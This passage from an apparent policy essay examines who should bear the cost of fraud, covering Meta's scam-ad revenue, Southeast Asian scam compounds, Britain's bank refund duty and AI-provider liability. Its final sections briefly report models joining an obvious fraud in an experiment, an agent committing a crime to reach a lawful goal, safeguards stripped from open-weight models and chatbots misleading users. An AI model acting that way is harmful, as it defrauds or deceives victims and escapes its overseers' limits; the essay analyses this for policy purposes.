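In *Con men and their enablers*, Huang and Orbach count fixers among the enablers who can keep a con man beyond the law's reach for decades. In a passage that This Is Common Sense reproduces, they think society can't eradicate confidence games, but that laws, policies and ethical norms may reduce the cost. *Toward a Multilevel Sociology of Fraud* (2024) similarly calls fraud "a collective social production", involving organisations and institutions as well as the swindler. If that's right, a government that can't catch the swindler may still be able to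 cut off the help he gets from others.

The word "enabler" covers very different conduct. Blonger knew what he was protecting, while a telephone company usually doesn't know that it is carrying a swindler's call. What an enabler knew and gained matters for blame. A different test can help decide who should pay. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The table applies these tests to a typical online investment fraud.

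| Enabler | What the swindler gets | What the enabler can see | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protectors of a scam compound | Land, guards, warning of raids | Most of the operation | Rent or a share |
| Advertising platform | Strangers' attention | The advert, the advertiser's record, complaints | Advertising fees |
| Telephone company | Calls and texts | Calling patterns, but seldom what people say | Small fees |
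| Bank | A way to collect the money | The payment and the customer's habits | Very little per payment |
| Cryptocurrency service | Fast transfers abroad | Wallet addresses and amounts | Transaction fees |
| AI provider | Drafts, translations, images | What the swindler types, but not the payment | Subscriptions or usage fees |

Courts have been reluctant to hold firms liable for fraud that their ordinary services make possible. ICC FraudNet's *Ponzi Banking* notes that banks often avoid civil liability for routine work that enables Ponzi schemes, in which the operator pays early investors with later investors' money. This is partly sensible, because a bank that had to answer for every customer's conduct would refuse anyone who looked risky, including many honest people. That argument is much weaker when a firm has good reason to think a particular customer is a swindler and keeps taking his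 money.

### Selling adverts to swindlers

Blonger's ropers had to find tourists in hotel lobbies, but an online swindler can pay a platform to show his offer to likely marks. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints articles from late 2025 about internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

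Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If the software's estimates are accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers it rates at 90% are swindlers, and all 100 can keep advertising. Meta charged suspected advertisers it didn't ban more to win its advertising auctions, so it sold fewer scam adverts but earned more from each one. A February 2025 document barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from doing anything that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million over six months.

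Meta also expected fines of up to $1 billion. But according to a November 2024 document, it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost. Like Blonger's $1,000 bond, a penalty that a business can comfortably pay out of the proceeds is just another expense.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a "selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but wouldn't give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. The higher charges, he said, had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's revenue. He also said that users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

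A fall in reports is weak evidence of a fall in fraud, because users may stop reporting swindlers if the platform ignores or wrongly rejects their reports. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company did this to 96% of users' valid reports about swindlers who had messaged them. One swindler took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it acted. By then a former colleague had lost C$40,000 because he thought he was dealing with a trusted friend.

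The best evidence that Meta could have done more comes from its business in China. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

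Unlike Blonger, Meta sells the same service to honest businesses, and nothing in the documents suggests that it wanted anyone to be robbed. But it knew roughly how much it was earning from fraud and had found a way to reduce that amount. That makes the case for liability stronger than it would be against a telephone company that didn't know who was calling.

### Did the compounds just move?

Scam compounds also have protectors, some of them armed. In May 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned the Karen National Army, a militia in Myanmar, accusing it of leasing land to compounds and guarding them. In October, the United States and Britain sanctioned the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. The company denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

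Other actions targeted the scam compounds themselves. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet access to towns with compounds across its border with Myanmar, and militias there then released about 7,000 people. That October, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and detained more than 2,000 people. Over 1,500 others fled into Thailand.

Some operations did move. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported in April 2025 that earlier crackdowns had pushed compounds into more remote parts of Southeast Asia and the same groups were expanding into Africa, South Asia and the Pacific. Their suppliers moved as well. In May 2025 the messaging service Telegram shut down the channels of Huione Guarantee, a marketplace where money launderers offered their services to swindlers. According to the blockchain-analysis firm Elliptic, many of the sellers went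 to Tudou Guarantee, a rival in which Huione owned a stake.

Moving still costs a gang money, because it has to find a new site, new workers and new officials to pay. But nobody has reliably counted compound workers before and after the raids, so we don't know how much of the business the raids destroyed.

Van Cise could prosecute Blonger because Blonger lived in his jurisdiction, an advantage these governments lack. A foreign prosecutor can't subpoena a militia, and the local police may work for the compound's landlord. Confiscating the owners' money is probably the closest substitute for prosecution, because they can't recover it by moving elsewhere. Raids that free captive workers are worth doing for the workers' sake, but they may leave the owners free to recruit more.

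### When the bank has to refund the victim

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised payment fraud, up to £85,000 each, normally within five business days. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Before then, a bank that held a swindler's mule account generally owed the victim nothing.

Frontier Economics found that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most, and some didn't cut them at all. Unusually high rates tend to fall on their own, so the new duty may not have caused the whole drop, but the firms told Frontier Economics that the duty had prompted or hastened their new controls.

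Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of the money lost. The payments regulator, the PSR (2026), gives a figure of 88%, or £316 million, for the first 18 months, but that covers only the 301,500 claims that qualified, out of about 438,300. The duty excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and payments for an unlawful purpose. A mark who thinks he is buying into a crooked scheme may therefore get nothing back, much like the marks who bet on a "certain" winner in the wire.

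There is reason to doubt that refunds have so far made people take less care, which is a common objection to having somebody else bear the loss. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed, though people could become less careful as more of them hear of it. Firms also rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, but this is weaker evidence because they told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use.

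Frontier Economics also compared the costs and benefits. The second half of the table rests on the assumptions that frauds that take longer to surface fell as much as the others, and that the duty caused all of the rise in international fraud.

| | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in fraud | 73 |
| Firms' extra costs of prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
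| Further fall in frauds not yet reported | 18 |
| Rise in international fraud | −39 |
| **Net benefit on these assumptions** | **−4 to 8** |

So the policy roughly breaks even if it drove all of that fraud abroad, and does better if it didn't. The calculation leaves out victims' distress and assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level, an assumption Frontier Economics considers too cautious. The industry's total refund bill didn't change, because fraud fell as refund rates rose, but one firm's refunds grew by the equivalent of 2.6% of its revenue.

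The duty also leaves out the firms where most of these frauds begin. About 69% of cases start on online platforms, and these account for 30% of the money lost. Calls and texts account for another 12% of cases but 31% of the money. Reuters reports that a British regulator linked Meta's products to 54% of scam losses in 2023, but that figure is probably a share of cases, since it is inconsistent with the 30%. Platforms and telephone companies pay nothing towards the refunds. The PSR says they should play their part, and plans to publish data showing which platforms swindlers use. In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on a rule that would make platforms compensate banks for refunding victims if the platforms had been told about the fraudulent content and left it up.

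Australia put duties on several industries at once. Its parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, and the government said it would start with banks, telephone companies and some digital platforms, including social media. These firms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, or face fines of up to about A$50 million. Victims don't get an automatic refund and have to show that a firm fell short of its duties. This is fairer to a firm that did everything it reasonably could, but harder on a victim who can't see what happened inside the bank, the telephone company and the platform. The British rule is simpler because the victim deals with one bank, and the banks split the cost of the refund.

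In the United States, federal law makes banks refund transfers that somebody else made from a customer's account, but not transfers the customer was tricked into making. Satyam and colleagues cite a Senate investigation of Zelle, a transfer service that large American banks own. In 2023 the three biggest of those banks refunded customers in only 12% of scams where the customer made the payment. Even for unauthorised transfers, they refunded only 38%, down from 62% in 2019. The federal consumer-finance agency sued Zelle's operator and the three banks in December 2024, then dropped the case in March 2025. Separately, Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, although courts still argue over how far it covers adverts.

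### Should AI providers pay?

The case for making AI providers pay starts with how much they control. As Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a developer sets an agent's safeguards and the standing instructions it follows in addition to the user's request. Those choices can greatly affect whether an agent takes part in a fraud. In Squire's free-furniture experiment, Grok always refused, while several other models always took part. If one company can build a model that refuses such an obvious fraud, a company whose model takes part can't easily claim it had no choice.

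Providers can also act on what they see, as OpenAI did when it banned the network near Poipet. But that investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, which suggests that a provider may notice little by itself. A request to translate a friendly greeting into Portuguese looks the same whether it comes from a swindler or a tourist. Unlike a bank, the provider also never sees the payment.

The provider's share of a loss is also hard to determine, because the victim might have paid anyway. Refunds work for banks because the stolen money can be traced through two accounts. There is no comparable way to divide a loss between the swindler's persuasion and the chatbot's help with the writing. Providers that had to pay regardless would probably read more private conversations and refuse more innocent requests.

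Krook is more concerned with cases where nobody seems to be responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Suppose a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent commits a crime to reach it. It might hire people through an online job site to do the physical work, and they might not know about the crime, just as some holders of mule accounts don't. The law doesn't recognise a guilty mind in software, and the user never asked for a crime. Krook would make developers strictly liable, without proof of fault, for public harm and systemic risks. Users would be responsible for commonly known risks and for deliberately getting around safeguards.

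The gap in responsibility is real, but for fraud it is narrower than it sounds. In nearly every known case a human swindler intended to take the money, so it is clear whom to blame and the difficulty is catching him.

Open-weight models limit what any of these rules can achieve. Their developers publish the model itself, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately and remove its safeguards. The developer can't watch for fraud or close an account. Strict rules for hosted chatbots would push some swindlers towards these models, just as stricter bank checks may have pushed some payments abroad. Compound managers who worry about surveillance through Chinese models would also lose that worry if they ran one on their own computers. The best open models are some months behind the best hosted ones, but that may not matter much to a swindler who needs a model to write patiently to victims.

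A duty of care therefore makes more sense for AI providers than a duty to refund. The law could require a provider to test whether its models will carry out obvious frauds, respond quickly to warnings from banks and platforms, and share what it knows about networks it has banned. A provider should pay when it ignores a specific warning and a victim then loses money, by the same reasoning as the European rule for platforms. These measures would not recover much money from a fraud operation that runs its own model, but they would stop hosted services from profiting from customers they have good reason to suspect.

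When a chatbot misleads its user and no swindler is involved, as the American states suing OpenAI allege, the objections about hidden customers and divided causes are much weaker. The provider trained the behaviour and is the only other party to the conversation.

The European Union's AI Act addresses this case more directly than fraud law does. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the distortion impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability, or social or economic situation. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, and the Act's preamble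 says the company need not have intended the harm.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Meta's revenue, 7% would be about $11 billion, which is much harder to treat as an expense than the $1 billion Meta expected to pay over scam adverts.

A swindler who sells fake investments through a chatbot would break this ban too, but he is already committing a crime and is unlikely to worry about an AI regulator. The ban matters more to companies that a regulator can locate and fine. Even for them, "significant harm" is a high threshold. The companion apps' hints that kept users chatting a little longer probably wouldn't meet it. A chatbot that persuaded a dependent user to stop taking necessary medicine might. A regulator would still have to show that the technique was "purposefully" manipulative, and lawyers will surely argue about whether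 that word applies to behavior that a model learned in training.
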